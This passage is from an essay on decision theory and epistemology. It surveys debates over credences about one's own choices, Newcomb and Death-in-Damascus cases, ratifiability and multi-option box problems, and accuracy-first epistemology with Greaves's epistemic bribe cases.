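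Hájek lists other uses for act credences. Game theorists who study correlated equilibrium, in which players respond to signals, usually assume that everyone knows the probability of every player's actions, including her own. In the theory of "trembling hands", each player allows for a tiny chance that she will make an unintended move. Skyrms's model of deliberation consists largely of changes in act credences. More fundamentally, Hájek thinks the main purpose of credences is to record uncertainty, and a person who hasn't decided yet is uncertain about what she will do. He quotes a comparison from the philosopher Edward Elliott. In the standard theory, how much you would like an event to happen plays no part in your choice, since your choice doesn't affect it, but nobody concludes that you have no preferences about events.

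The most important use of act credences here is in causal decision theory, which can't score options without them in cases like the walker's. Neither side can use this point to persuade the other, because Hájek takes it as a reason to accept act credences and Levi takes it as a reason to reject causal decision theory. Levi also rejects, for the same reason, Jeffrey's original version of the evidential theory, which assigned a probability to every proposition. He keeps theories that score an option using only the probabilities of consequences given that option.

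Levi even doubts that Newcomb's Problem is a proper decision problem. On the usual description, he says, we know how likely people are to make a choice given that the predictor foresaw it. Suppose 90% of those predicted to open one door open one, and 90% of those predicted to open both open both. The news value of opening one door depends on the reverse probability, that the predictor foresaw this choice given that the contestant makes it. If half of all predictions are for one door, this probability is 0.45/0.5 = 0.9. If only a tenth are, it is 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. So we have to know how common each prediction is, and from that we can also work out how likely the contestant is to open one door, which is 0.5 in the first case and 0.18 in the second.

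On this description, the news value of opening one door also depends on how likely the contestant thinks she is to do so. It is $900,000 if she thinks she is 50% likely to and $500,000 if she thinks she is 18% likely to. News values stayed fixed in the earlier version because Gallow's bots are right 51% of the time whichever choice a contestant makes, which directly gives the probability of each prediction given each choice. Levi's objection doesn't apply to that version, and his own way of scoring options would seem to recommend opening one door in it.

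### Credences that vanish

Some defenders of the strong thesis argue from the nature of agency. Huw Price has said that a deliberating person has no evidence about how she will choose. Hájek answers that she knows how she has chosen before and how people like her choose, and that she can also feel her own inclinations, which nobody else can. Jennie Louise has discussed the suggestion that predicting yourself means treating yourself as an object pushed around by causes rather than as an agent. Hájek replies that your friends predict you all the time and still think of you as an agent.

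He also objects to each step of Levi's argument. A rational person needn't be certain that she is rational. Even if she were, she might not yet have worked out which option is best, so the others would still be possibilities for her. And someone who is certain that she will order red wine is still able to order white.

The strong thesis also has odd consequences. Over dinner, you can surely judge that you are more likely to order red wine than to order red wine followed by port, and that both are more likely than your drinking a shot of petrol. The thesis rules out these judgments. If you have been predicting what a stranger will choose and then discover that the stranger is you, it implies that your credences about the choice should disappear at that moment. It also rules out some credences about other people. If you are choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and you believe your wife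 will worry if and only if you go to Iraq, you can't have a credence about whether she will worry.

Liu and Price (2019) reply in *Heart of DARCness* that such gaps are common. (DARC is Hájek's acronym for the thesis, "Deliberation Annihilates Reflexive Credences".) Suppose Miss Marple was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she found important new evidence, which she is still thinking over. It would be misleading to report that she is 75% confident, but she hasn't arrived at a new figure yet. If she also believes that a guilty butler would strike again, her credence in a second murder is suspended too.

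This is a good answer to the complaint that gaps would wreck probability theory, since anyone who takes time to think will have them. It is weaker support for the claim that a deliberator must have a gap. We could also say that Marple still has her old credence, marked as under review, and Liu and Price regard the choice between these descriptions as a matter of terminology. The analogy also doesn't explain why a diner who has been thinking for ten minutes can't say that she is leaning towards the red.

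### Odds of 30% that are up to you

Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, takes a position in between. She thinks Hájek's choices between wines are too easy to show the problem, and borrows a harder one from Berislav Marušić. You are thinking of running a marathon, which means months of training, and you have kept about 30% of your past exercise resolutions. If you believe you will keep this one, you seem to be ignoring your evidence, but if you believe you probably won't, it is hard to see how you could sincerely resolve to do it. Vavova thinks a woman considering a career in philosophy faces the same puzzle if she knows that women are more likely than men to leave the field.

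Vavova compares this with a marathon that admits runners by lottery, where you would certainly do the training but have a 30% chance of getting a place. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on your running in both cases. But it is a mistake to treat the cases alike while you are deciding, because you would be treating something that is up to you as if it were not, and you may even cause yourself to fail. Ignoring the 30% would also be a mistake, because knowing the odds can help you plan. For example, a smoker who knows how hard it is to quit can choose a calm month and ask friends for help. She concludes that deliberation complicates prediction but does not prevent it.

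She suggests that your credence that you will give up could be lower than your record implies, because giving up is under your control. Or you could accept the figure your record implies but hold it less firmly than you hold the odds in the lottery. She doesn't develop either suggestion, and acknowledges that the first conflicts with the principle that credences should match known chances.

Her example is a weaker test of the strong thesis than it seems, because whether you run the marathon depends on many choices you will make months from now, and Levi already allows predictions of later choices. Today you can choose only to sign up or to resolve to train. But Vavova's distinction does matter for measures of value. A person who scores signing up with a flat 30% is using a figure that her own resolve might change. If she takes the low score as a reason not to try, using the figure will have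 helped make it true.

### Joyce on setting the evidence aside

James Joyce rejects the strong thesis but agrees that act credences are unusual. In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (2007), he holds that deliberating agents are "free to believe what they want about their own actions". He calls this the evidential autonomy thesis. Someone who is deciding may set aside any evidence about what she is likely to do, even a long record of doing the opposite. This applies only to the choice she is now making, and only if she sees the act as under her control.

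His reason is that beliefs about one's own decisions can fulfil themselves. Suppose you are sure that if you decide on A, you will do A. Then becoming convinced that you have decided for or against A gives you equally good evidence that you will act accordingly, so your evidence will support whichever belief you form. As you deliberate, your confidence that you will choose A rises when A looks better than its rivals and falls when it looks worse. This isn't wishful thinking, as it would be if you were predicting the weather, because the belief helps to make the decision.

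Joyce still thinks it is always a fallacy to reason "I am likely to do A, so I should do A". He avoids it by keeping an act's probability out of the calculation of its own expected utility. But this rules out only the direct step from likelihood to advisability. Joyce's rule allows an act's probability to affect its expected utility indirectly, through the credences in states, as it does in all the earlier cases of decision dependence with a predictor.

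### Is the dispute only about words?

Liu and Price (2019) argue in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* that Joyce and Levi agree about more than they think. They begin with Frank Ramsey, who in the 1920s defined a person's degrees of belief by the gambles she would accept. In his model, an agent's choices reveal her credences about everything except the choice she is making, because a bet on that choice just adds to the payoff of one option, as the 10 did for A. Ramsey thought of the act an agent is considering as something she can make true or false, rather than something she is trying to find out about.

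Joyce describes the state of a person halfway to a decision as a partial belief about what she will do. Ramsey and Levi would call it a partly formed intention, because they reserve "belief" for states that are constrained by evidence in the ordinary way. Both sides agree that the state exists, that it comes in degrees, and that it doesn't have to match her past record. Liu and Price conclude that the disagreement is mostly about what to call it.

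They think Joyce hasn't fully explained why the evidence can be set aside. Imagine a coin with "The result is heads" written on one side and "The result is tails" on the other. Whichever statement lands face up will be true. But if you know the coin is biased towards heads, you should still expect heads before you toss it. So you still have to consider the evidence before you form a belief, even if the belief will be true once you have it.

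Their own explanation is transparency, an idea they take from Richard Moran. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you answer by looking out of the window rather than by examining your state of mind. In the same way, you normally answer "What am I going to do?" by working out what to do. You then know what you will do because you have decided, whereas an observer would need evidence about you.

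Their example is a guest at a bed and breakfast who has been wrong all week about whether he would order toast. The owner asks him whether he will have toast, and whether he expects to order it today. For someone answering the first question, the second only repeats it. His phone could predict his order from his past breakfasts, and we could describe the guest and the phone together as an agent with an act credence. But the phone doesn't take responsibility for the order, so on Moran's conception of an agent, it isn't part of the one deciding.

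On this account, Joyce's thesis is slightly too weak. He says that a deliberator may ignore the evidence about what she will do, which suggests that she could use it if she liked. Liu and Price think that while she is deliberating, she isn't considering what she is likely to do at all. She can still act on a reason like "I said I would, and I want to prove myself right", but that reason is based on her having made the prediction, not on her present credence.

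Liu and Price are probably right about much of what Joyce and Levi say about agency, but whether we call the agent's state a credence or an intention changes the calculation. Suppose the traveller is 80% of the way to choosing Aleppo. If this counts as a credence of 0.8, her credence that Death is in Aleppo is 0.5 and each city scores 5. If it is only an intention, she has no credence about where Death is, and neither city has a causal utility. Liu and Price allow that after each step towards a decision she could form a credence based on how far she has got. She would then have the 0.5 again, and the value of each city would again depend on how likely she thinks she is to choose it. Levi would have to say that she may not use this credence to score the cities, which is a disagreement about how to choose.

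### A number you set or a number you find out

The more freely an agent can set her credence about her own act, the less that credence should affect the act's causal utility. This matters because the comparison with Goodhart's law looks worst for causal utility if she can set that credence at will, as Joyce says she can. The freedom Joyce describes covers beliefs about one's own act and doesn't extend to the weather. If the walker becomes confident of leaving the umbrella simply by resolving to, her credence in rain should stay the same, because her resolution isn't based on the forecast.

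This defence fails against a predictor who foresees free decisions too. On Joyce's view, the traveller looking for cake may make herself certain of going to either city, and whichever she picks will then score higher. That score is an accurate forecast, so this isn't a true case of Goodhart's law, in which the score would stop tracking what it measures. But if she can choose her self-prediction, she needs some other reason to prefer one, and causal utility calculated from her current credences doesn't provide it.

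If Hájek is right that act credences must be based on evidence, the dependence is easier to defend. The traveller's 90% would have to come from evidence such as past trips to Aleppo or her having looked up the road there. She can't change it just because she would like a different score, and when it does change, the scores should change for the same reason they would after a letter from her godmother. But she is then more firmly bound by her initial credence, because she can't escape the verdict for Aleppo just by deciding to expect something else.

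## Three boxes, and measures that leave the self-prediction out

Another solution is to score options without using act credences. *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability* calls a decision theory stable if it can rank the options using only the value of each option in each state and the agent's credence in each state given each option. For the traveller looking for cake, these are the values 10 and 0 and the probabilities 90% and 60%. They stay the same as she makes up her mind, so a stable theory always ranks her options the same way.

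Evidential decision theory is the most familiar stable theory. V(Damascus) is 9 as long as the traveller thinks there is some chance above zero that she will go there. The theory's drawback is that it recommends opening only one door in Newcomb's Problem, but many evidentialists are happy with that advice. Ahmed and the philosopher Jack Spencer found a problem that is harder for them to dismiss.

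*Objective Value is Always Newcombizable* (2020) argues that evidential decision theory is incompatible with options having objective values, which depend on the facts and not on what the agent believes. If such values exist, a decision theory should allow an agent who is certain which of her options has the highest value to choose that option. Schwarz points out that the evidential and causal scores agree once we fix what each option would bring about. So evidential decision theory can conflict with this requirement only when the agent knows which option is better without knowing how good either is.

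The contestant on the television show is in that position if an option's objective value is the money it would bring her. She is certain that opening both doors is better by $10,000, yet evidential decision theory forbids it. An evidentialist can deny that the money determines which option is objectively better, and Ahmed and Spencer agree that the argument from Newcomb's Problem fails. But they argue that whatever objective value is, someone could face a choice with the same structure in which objective value itself is at stake. One of them is inclined to give up evidential decision theory, and the other to give up objective values. Giving up objective values is less drastic than it sounds, because an evidentialist can still agree that there is $10,000 behind the second door and deny only that this makes opening it the better option.

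### Wedgwood's benchmark

Some philosophers want a stable theory on which the agent should open both doors. Wedgwood, in *Gandalf’s Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, keeps the evidentialist's conditional credences but changes the values multiplied by them. The title refers to a scene in Tolkien where Frodo wishes he lived in better times, and Gandalf answers that we only have to decide what to do with the time we are given. Wedgwood takes this "time" to be the state the agent is in. She can't affect that state, so her choice should depend on how her options compare within it, not on how pleasant it is.

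His case for conditional credences starts from belief. The sentence "It is raining and I don't believe that it is raining" may be true of you, and your evidence may support it, but you shouldn't believe it, because it would be false if you did. He concludes that you should decide whether to believe a proposition by its probability given that you believe it. Likewise, you should choose between options by how good each is likely to be given that you choose it.

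For a choice between two options, his benchmark in each state is the average of the two options' values there. An option's score is how far the agent expects its value to exceed the benchmark, given that she chooses it. On the television show, opening both doors is always worth $5,000 more than the benchmark and opening one is always worth $5,000 less, so the contestant should open both.

The theory also implies that Paul shouldn't press Egan's button. Pressing has a value of −100 if he is a psychopath and 10 if he isn't, and not pressing has a value of 0 either way, so the benchmarks are −50 and 5. If his choice is conclusive evidence of whether he is a psychopath, pressing scores −100 − (−50) = −50 and not pressing scores 0 − 5 = −5.

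Wedgwood prefers a benchmark in the middle because using the value of the worst option in each state would score Paul's two options equally. The score would then measure relief at having avoided the worst option. Whatever Paul does, he learns that he has taken the worse option, so both options would score zero, although he loses 100 by pressing and only 10 by not pressing.

The average causes trouble when there are more options. In his example, a predictor who is always right has put these sums in two boxes:

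| | Predicted Left | Predicted Right |
|---|---|---|
| Left box | $100 | $1,000 |
| Right box | $120 | $500 |

The benchmarks are 110 and 750, so Left scores −10 and Right −250, and you should take Left. But you also have many terrible options, such as giving all your money to a politician you despise. If we count two of them, each worth −1,000 in both states, the benchmarks fall to −445 and −125. Left then scores 545 and Right 625, so you should take Right.

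The number of extra options matters, but how bad they are does not. As their number grows, the benchmarks in the two states get closer together. A benchmark that is the same in every state subtracts a constant from each news value, so the theory approaches evidential decision theory. On the television show, three equally terrible extra options are enough to make the theory recommend opening one door.

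Wedgwood responds by excluding two kinds of option from the average. He leaves out any option that another option dominates, meaning the other is at least as good in every state and better in some. He also leaves out any option the agent is virtually certain she will never choose.

### Weighting the benchmark by self-prediction

Leaving out options because the agent is sure she won't choose them makes the benchmark depend on her self-prediction again, though only in the extreme case. It would be more natural to weight every option in the benchmark by its act credence, so that an option's weight shrinks gradually as she becomes more confident she won't choose it. Terrible options would then count for almost nothing.

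Weighting by act credence would also solve a problem about how to count options. Suppose the cake-seeking traveller can take one road to Aleppo or any of five equally good roads to Damascus. If each road is an option, the plain average is 10/6 when the cake is in Aleppo and 50/6 when it is in Damascus. Going to Aleppo then scores 6 − (0.6 × 10/6 + 0.4 × 50/6), or about 1.67, and each road to Damascus scores about 1.33. With one road to each city, Damascus would have scored 4 and Aleppo 1, so the extra roads reverse the ranking. Weighting by act credence avoids this reversal because the five roads share the credence that a single road to Damascus would have had.

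But the dependence then returns in full. Let a be her credence that she will go to Aleppo, with one road to each city. The closer a is to 1, the closer the benchmark is to Aleppo's own value, so Aleppo beats the benchmark by only (1 − a) times as much as it beats Damascus. If she goes to Aleppo, she expects it to beat Damascus by 6 − 4 = 2, and if she goes to Damascus, she expects it to beat Aleppo by 9 − 1 = 8. The scores are therefore

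Aleppo: 2(1 − a)
Damascus: 8a.

| Credence that she will go to Aleppo (a) | Aleppo | Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 7.2 |

Under the weighted benchmark, a traveller who is confident of going to Damascus should go to Aleppo, because an option she is sure to take becomes the benchmark and scores zero. This makes the choice self-frustrating, whereas on causal utility it was self-reinforcing. An option she was sure to take also scored zero on Jeffrey's scale, but that did not change the ranking.

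Goodhart's law fits the weighted benchmark better than it fits causal utility. The traveller could make Aleppo score higher than Damascus on the weighted benchmark by convincing herself that she was going to Damascus, even though that conviction is, if anything, evidence that the cake is in Damascus.

### Graded ratifiability and improvement news

With two options, the agent can compare them directly instead of using the benchmark, because an option exceeds the average of the two by half as much as it exceeds the other. David James Barnett proposed this comparison in *Graded Ratifiability* (2022). His theory takes into account how far an option would be ahead or behind, so it can rank two options that both fail Jeffrey's pass-or-fail test.

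Gallow makes the same comparison in what he calls improvement news. He defines

I_A(A,B) = the sum, over every state K, of P(K|A) × (the value of A in K − the value of B in K)

N(A,B) = I_A(A,B) − I_B(B,A).

I_A(A,B) is how much better than B the agent would expect A to be if she chose A. If N(A,B) is positive, she has reason to prefer A. In the two Damascus cases, the numbers come from the scores the cities have when the traveller is certain where she is going:

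| | Aleppo's advantage if she goes there | Damascus's advantage if she goes there | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 4 − 6 = −2 | 1 − 9 = −8 | 6 in favour of Aleppo |
| Cake | 6 − 4 = 2 | 9 − 1 = 8 | 6 in favour of Damascus |

These verdicts match those of evidential decision theory, but on the television show N is 20,000 in favour of opening both doors. For Lefty and Righty, the boxes with equal contents, N is zero.

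Gallow accepts managing the news but thinks evidentialists manage the wrong kind, because they count news about what is already there, such as the million behind door 1. He thinks an agent should count only news about how much her own act would improve on what is there. News about what the traveller's choice will achieve seems relevant in a way that the million isn't, even if she can't control that either, since the cake's location settles which city is better.

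However, news about the world can also get in another way. Suppose Death always predicts correctly where the traveller will go but sometimes takes the day off, in which case she survives wherever she is. He is off half the time when people go to Aleppo and never when they go to Damascus, though nobody's choice affects when he is off. Surviving is worth 10. The cities are equally bad for her if Death is working and equally good if he is off, so she seems to have no reason to prefer either.

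But if she goes to Aleppo, she expects it to be worse than Damascus by 5 (0.5 × 10), and if she goes to Damascus, she expects it to be worse than Aleppo by 10. N favours Aleppo by 5. She would be going to Aleppo because going there is a sign that her choice doesn't matter, which looks very much like news about what the world has provided.

The verdict violates the sure-thing principle, under which she should ignore the days off. *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability* proves that a stable theory can't satisfy the principle if it ranks all the options without cycles and meets two other conditions. The theory must never recommend an option that is certain to turn out worse than every alternative, and it must allow someone who is neutral about risk to treat an expected $50 like a sure $50. Anyone who finds the principle obvious therefore has a reason to accept an unstable theory.

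### The three boxes

The choices so far have had two options each. Gallow tests the theories on a choice between three boxes, P, Q and R, of which you may take one. A predictor has guessed which one you will take. If he guessed P, there is $50 in R. If he guessed Q, there is $150 in P, and if he guessed R, there is $100 in Q. The other two boxes are empty. He is right 80% of the time and makes each of the two possible mistakes 10% of the time.

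If you are certain that you will take Q, for instance, you think it 80% likely that P contains $150, so P scores 120. The full set of causal utilities is:

| | Certain of P | Certain of Q | Certain of R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of P | 15 | 120 | 15 |
| Score of Q | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| Score of R | 40 | 5 | 5 |

The news values are on the diagonal. P has the highest, 15, so an evidentialist takes it. Under causal decision theory, someone certain she will take P should take R, someone certain of R should take Q, and someone certain of Q should take P. The three boxes tie only when her credences that she will take P, Q and R are about 63.6%, 11.7% and 24.7%. Each box then has a causal expected value of about 27, although people who choose in those proportions win an average of about $12.

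Comparing the boxes two at a time gives:

| Pair | Advantage of the first if you take it | Advantage of the second if you take it | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 15 − 10 = 5 | 10 − 120 = −110 | 115 in favour of P |
| Q and R | 10 − 5 = 5 | 5 − 80 = −75 | 80 in favour of Q |
| R and P | 5 − 15 = −10 | 15 − 40 = −25 | 15 in favour of R |

On Barnett's theory, you should prefer one option to another whenever you would choose it if they were the only two. You should therefore prefer P to Q, Q to R, and R to P. Barnett recognises that his theory produces such cycles. You can't use a cycle to decide which box to take, because you prefer another box to whichever one you pick.

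Gallow thinks cyclic preferences are irrational and is inclined to think they are impossible. Someone who prefers P to Q and Q to R is disposed to trade R for Q and then Q for P. That amounts to trading R for P, so she can't also be firmly disposed to trade P for R.

He instead treats each comparison as a reason, and the size of N as its strength. You list the reasons from strongest to weakest and work down the list, crossing out any that would complete a cycle with those you have kept. Here you keep the reasons for preferring P to Q (115) and Q to R (80), and cross out the reason for preferring R to P (15), so you rank P first, then Q, then R. The method comes from the economist Nicolaus Tideman, who designed it for elections in which voters as a group prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

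If every prize were $100, each N would be 70 and you would have no single weakest reason to drop. Gallow then considers each way of breaking the tie and permits any option that comes first on at least one of them, so you could choose any of the three boxes.

Abelard Podgorski's *Tournament Decision Theory* (2022) also compares the options in pairs and picks a winner from the overall results. The outcome here depends on how those results are scored. Each box wins one contest and loses one, so counting wins gives a three-way tie. Adding up the margins puts P first with 115 − 15 = 100, against −35 for Q and −65 for R.

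Wedgwood's average benchmark also ranks P first, at about −6.7, but puts R (−28.3) above Q (−35). So the evidentialist, Gallow and Wedgwood all take P. If someone removes Q but leaves the probabilities and prizes as they were, the evidentialist still takes P, while Gallow and Wedgwood switch to R.

### When an extra option changes the choice

Oddly, Q makes this difference even though neither theory recommends taking it. A diner who chooses fish when the menu offers fish and steak shouldn't switch to steak on hearing that there is also chicken. Decision theorists call this principle the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

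Wedgwood uses a three-box cycle of his own to show that his theory must break this principle wherever he puts the benchmark. If the pairwise choices form a cycle, any ranking of all three boxes must reverse at least one of those choices. He doesn't see this as a problem, because a choice between two boxes is a different situation from a choice between three, and nobody can be in both at once. His theory evaluates an option by comparing it with the others available, so he expects the ranking to change when they do. He accepts only a weaker principle, that someone facing three boxes should rank any two of them the same way whether or not she is thinking about the third.

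This reply is consistent, but it makes the terrible options harder to dismiss, because he has to explain why Q may affect the choice between P and R when giving your money to a politician may not. He answers that a rational person takes Q seriously, but his test for this again depends partly on her self-prediction, namely whether she is virtually certain that she won't choose Q.

Causal decision theory also seems to break the independence principle in a decision Gallow presents in *Escaping the Cycle*. *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability* gives a simpler case with three doors. Opening P wins $100, and opening X loses $100. Opening Q wins $101 if a perfect predictor foresaw that you would open X, and nothing otherwise. If you are nearly certain that you will open X, causal decision theory tells you to open Q. You would then almost certainly get nothing, because the predictor would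 have foreseen that you would open Q. If you couldn't open X, the theory would tell you to open P.

Gallow's theory has some protection against irrelevant options. If an option would be chosen over each of the others in a pairwise choice, it is also chosen when all of them are available. Adding a duplicate of an option never changes how the others rank. Suppose five roads lead to Aleppo and one leads to Damascus. A causal decision theorist who starts out thinking she is equally likely to take each road has a credence of 5/6 that she will go to Aleppo. This is above the 0.8 at which the scores cross, so she looks for cake in Aleppo. Gallow's traveller goes to Damascus regardless of how many roads lead to each city.

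### Choosing an option that another beats

On Gallow's theory, an unratifiable option can be the best choice even when a ratifiable one is available. He illustrates this with a case from Skyrms that has three shells, F, G and H. Shell F always hides $1. If a perfect predictor foresaw that you would choose F, there is nothing under G or H. If the predictor foresaw G, there is $9 under G and $10 under H. If the predictor foresaw H, there is $10 under G and $9 under H.

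Only F is ratifiable, because anyone who takes G or H knows that she could have had a dollar more. But she still gets $9, while someone who takes F gets $1. N is 8 − 1 = 7 in favour of G over F, and the same for H over F, so F comes last. This ranking hardly seems a flaw in the theory.

Gallow's version of a case from Spencer and Wells's *Why Take Both Boxes?* shows the advantage of ignoring self-predictions most clearly. A predictor called the Frustrator is right 80% of the time, and her mistakes are evenly split. If she predicted that you would take box A, she put $100 in B and nothing in A. If she predicted B, she did the reverse. Box C always contains $40, and if she predicted that you would take it, she put $40 in both A and B.

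People who take A or B get an average of $14, so C looks like the sensible choice, and N favours C over either of them by 24. But at every possible self-prediction, the causal utilities of A and B add up to at least 84, so at least one of them scores higher than C. Causal decision theory therefore never recommends C.

Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, replies that this holds only for someone neutral about risk. A risk-averse causal decision theorist can take the safe $40. If risk aversion is irrational, the intuition in favour of C is suspect too. This reply weakens the case against causal decision theory, but the choice still depends on self-prediction. Someone certain she will take A thinks B is 80% likely to contain $100, so she would have to be very risk-averse to settle for $40.

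Spencer and Wells describe another case, in which the sensible choice seems to be a dominated option. You point at a black box or a white one and get what is inside. If the Frustrator predicted you would point at the black box, she put $100 in the white one, and if she predicted white, she put it in the black one. She is always right about people who point with their left hand, but right only half the time about people who point with their right. Pointing with your right hand costs a small fee, say $5.

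Whichever box has the money, pointing at a given box with your left hand leaves you $5 better off than pointing at it with your right. But people who use their left hand get nothing, and people who use their right average $45. In Gallow's theory, you have a reason of strength 10 to point at black with your left hand rather than your right, and the same for white. You also have a reason of strength 90 to point at black with your right hand rather than at white with your left, and the same with the colours reversed. These four reasons form a cycle, so Gallow discards one of the two weak ones, which are tied. After considering every way of breaking the tie, he permits pointing at either box, but only with the right hand.

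Gallow permits a dominated option, even though dominance is the usual argument for opening both doors in Newcomb's Problem. He replies that every option here has something better than it, and that "everyone's sin is no one's sin." If God offers you as many days in heaven as the number you name, every number is worse than some other, but you must be allowed to name one. In Newcomb's Problem, nothing is better than opening both doors, so this defense doesn't apply to opening one.

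Wedgwood can't say this. His rule removes dominated options before it compares the rest. Here it removes both ways of pointing with the right hand, and the two options that remain both get you nothing.

### Knowing that an option is best

The most direct recent criticism comes from Spencer (2023), who argues in *Can It Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best?* that graded ratifiability conflicts with the platitude that a person may always knowingly choose her best option.

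The Nice Demon shows how this can happen. He pays 1 for A and 2 for B, but only if he foresaw the choice. Suppose he is always right, and a woman knows that she will choose A. She then knows that A is her best option, because it will get her 1 and B would get her nothing. But A's advantage over B if she chooses A is 1, and B's advantage over A if she chooses B is 2, so by graded ratifiability she should choose B.

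In *It Can Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best*, Gallow agrees that defenders of the theory have to reject the platitude, but he argues that causal decision theory and Spencer's own theory conflict with it too. This is plausible if people can know things without being certain of them. A homeowner may know that she won't buy fire insurance and that her house won't burn down this year, so going without insurance is her best option. But if her credence in a fire is 1 in 1,000, the house is worth $400,000 and the premium is $300, she should insure according to every ordinary theory of expected value.

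In the Nice Demon, by contrast, the conflict doesn't depend on a small remaining doubt. However close the woman gets to certainty that she will choose A, graded ratifiability still recommends B, while causal decision theory permits A. So this case leaves Spencer with an objection that the homeowner's case doesn't answer. But the platitude may be less secure here than it sounds, because the woman's only reason for thinking that A is best is that she is going to choose it, and people who choose B get twice as much.

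## The leap that succeeds if you believe it will

In the Damascus cases, the traveller used a credence about herself to choose between cities. Sometimes a person has to settle only on a credence, and that credence affects whether what she is predicting happens. The credence's score is then its accuracy, meaning how close it is to the truth. Supporters of accuracy-first epistemology hold that accuracy is the basic good credences can have, and they try to justify the rules of rational belief as good ways to get it.

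They often measure accuracy by the Brier penalty, the squared distance between a credence and the truth, where truth counts as 1 and falsehood as 0. If you are 0.7 confident of rain, your penalty is 0.3² = 0.09 if it rains and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Let p be the chance of rain. A credence of x then has an expected penalty of

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x²,

which is lowest when x = p. If p is 0.7, a credence of 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.21 and a credence of 1 has an expected penalty of 0.3, so you gain nothing by exaggerating. This is why aiming at accuracy usually means following your evidence. But the calculation assumes that p stays the same whatever you believe.

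### Credences that move the chance

In 2013 the philosopher Hilary Greaves published several cases in which p doesn't stay the same. In Leap, Bob is about to jump across a chasm. Confidence helps him, and his chance of clearing it equals his credence x that he will. In Promotion, Alice's insecure boss prefers to promote people who lack confidence. She can't fake a lack of confidence, so if her credence that she will get the promotion is x, her chance of getting it is 1 − x.

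Putting these chances in place of p gives the expected penalties:

For the leap, x(1 − x)² + (1 − x)x² simplifies to x(1 − x). For the promotion, (1 − x)(1 − x)² + x × x² simplifies to 1 − 3x + 3x².

| Credence (x) | Penalty in Leap | Penalty in Promotion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.4375 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.1875 | 0.4375 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

Bob is sure to be exactly right if he is certain of success or failure, and he does worst if he is evenly split. But whatever credence he has, his chance of success matches it, so every credence is a fixed point, a prediction that is correct if he holds it. Greaves felt pulled both ways about whether Bob is allowed to be uncertain. Alice's case seemed easier to Greaves, because 0.5 is the only credence that matches the chance and also has the lowest penalty.

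Few people can adopt a credence at will. Carr points out in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief* that the theory doesn't need them to, since it can assess the credences people find themselves with.

### Denying the child on the grass

In Imps, another of Greaves's cases, Emily is walking through a garden and sees a child playing on the grass. Ten more children are in a summerhouse and can read her mind. If x is her credence that there is a child in front of her, each of the ten will come out to play with chance 1 − 0.5x. Emily needs a credence about the child she can see and one about whether each of the others will come out.

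There is a child in front of her, so x costs her (1 − x)². For each of the ten, the best she can do is match the chance, which costs 0.5x(1 − 0.5x). Her total expected penalty is

(1 − x)² + 10 × 0.5x(1 − 0.5x) = 1 + 3x − 1.5x².

If she believes her eyes, x is 1, each of the ten children has a 50% chance of coming out, and the total is 2.5, the highest that any value of x gives. If she becomes certain that the grass is empty, she can be certain that all ten will come out, and the total is 1. Greaves calls this an epistemic bribe.

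If she believes her eyes, each child in the summerhouse adds 0.25 to her Brier penalty, so five children would be enough to make the bribe worth taking. These numbers depend on using the Brier penalty, but Konek and Levinstein note in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* that one could construct a similar bribe for any measure of accuracy.

Imps matches Goodhart's law more closely than any of the earlier cases. A low expected penalty is normally a sign that someone has followed her evidence. Once Emily aims at the penalty itself, she can lower it by denying what she sees, because her denial changes the world in a way that makes ten other things easier to predict. The traveller fleeing Death had an average score that was too high as a forecast, whereas Emily's is correct, since she really would be more accurate overall. But her score no longer measures how well she responds to her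 evidence. It is hard to accept that Emily should disbelieve in a child she can plainly see, though someone who cares only about accuracy could deny that anything has gone wrong, just as an official who only ever wanted to sell fewer rings would be happy with the fall in ring sales.

### Scoring the state or the act

Konek and Levinstein want to keep accuracy as the basic good and still say that Emily is irrational if she takes the bribe. They borrow the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a man who shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when butter is on his list, the mistake is in his shopping. If the detective then writes down butter, the mistake is in the record. Acts, like the shopping, are supposed to make the world fit our desires, while beliefs, like the record, are supposed to fit the world.

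They conclude that the act of adopting a credence and the state of having it need different scores. Causal decision theory can score the act by what it brings about, as it scores any other act. The state should be scored by how well it fits the world as it now is, according to the agent's best estimate.

Suppose Emily takes the bribe. She knows that all ten children will come out, and her evidence still shows a child on the grass. As things stand, a state of certainty about all eleven would have no penalty, so she ought to think it more accurate than her own. Konek and Levinstein therefore count her state as irrational. If she moved to the other state, each of the ten would come out with a chance of only 0.5, and her expected penalty would rise from 1 to 5. They accept this, but they think it bears only on whether adopting that state would be useful.

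They also doubt that adopting a credence is a single act. Imagine that Emily has two mental switches. Either one would make her certain that the grass is empty, but the children respond to only one of them. Someone who wanted accuracy would care which switch she used, even though both switches produce the same credence about the grass.

On Konek and Levinstein's view, Bob may have any credence in his success, while Alice is irrational unless hers is 0.5. But Alice's preferences depend on her current credence. If it is 0.3, the chance is 0.7, and she would rather have a credence of 0.7. If it were 0.7, the chance would be 0.3, and she would rather have 0.3. She is in the same position as the traveller who keeps changing cities to avoid Death. If we score acts instead of states, adopting 0.5 is best whatever she believes now. So in this case, scoring states makes the ranking unstable, and Konek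 and Levinstein admit that their theory implies only that Alice is in a bad state and gives no guidance on how to leave it.

Accuracy-first epistemology was supposed to explain the rules of belief as means to accuracy, but this version tells Emily to give up accuracy she could have had. Konek and Levinstein reply with an analogy to choosing a birthday present. You could buy your partner socks and give her a pill that makes her want them. This would match the gift to her desires more reliably than trying to find out what she wants, but it would do so by changing her desires to fit the gift. Similarly, they say, the rules of belief are a good means of becoming accurate by fitting your credences to the world.

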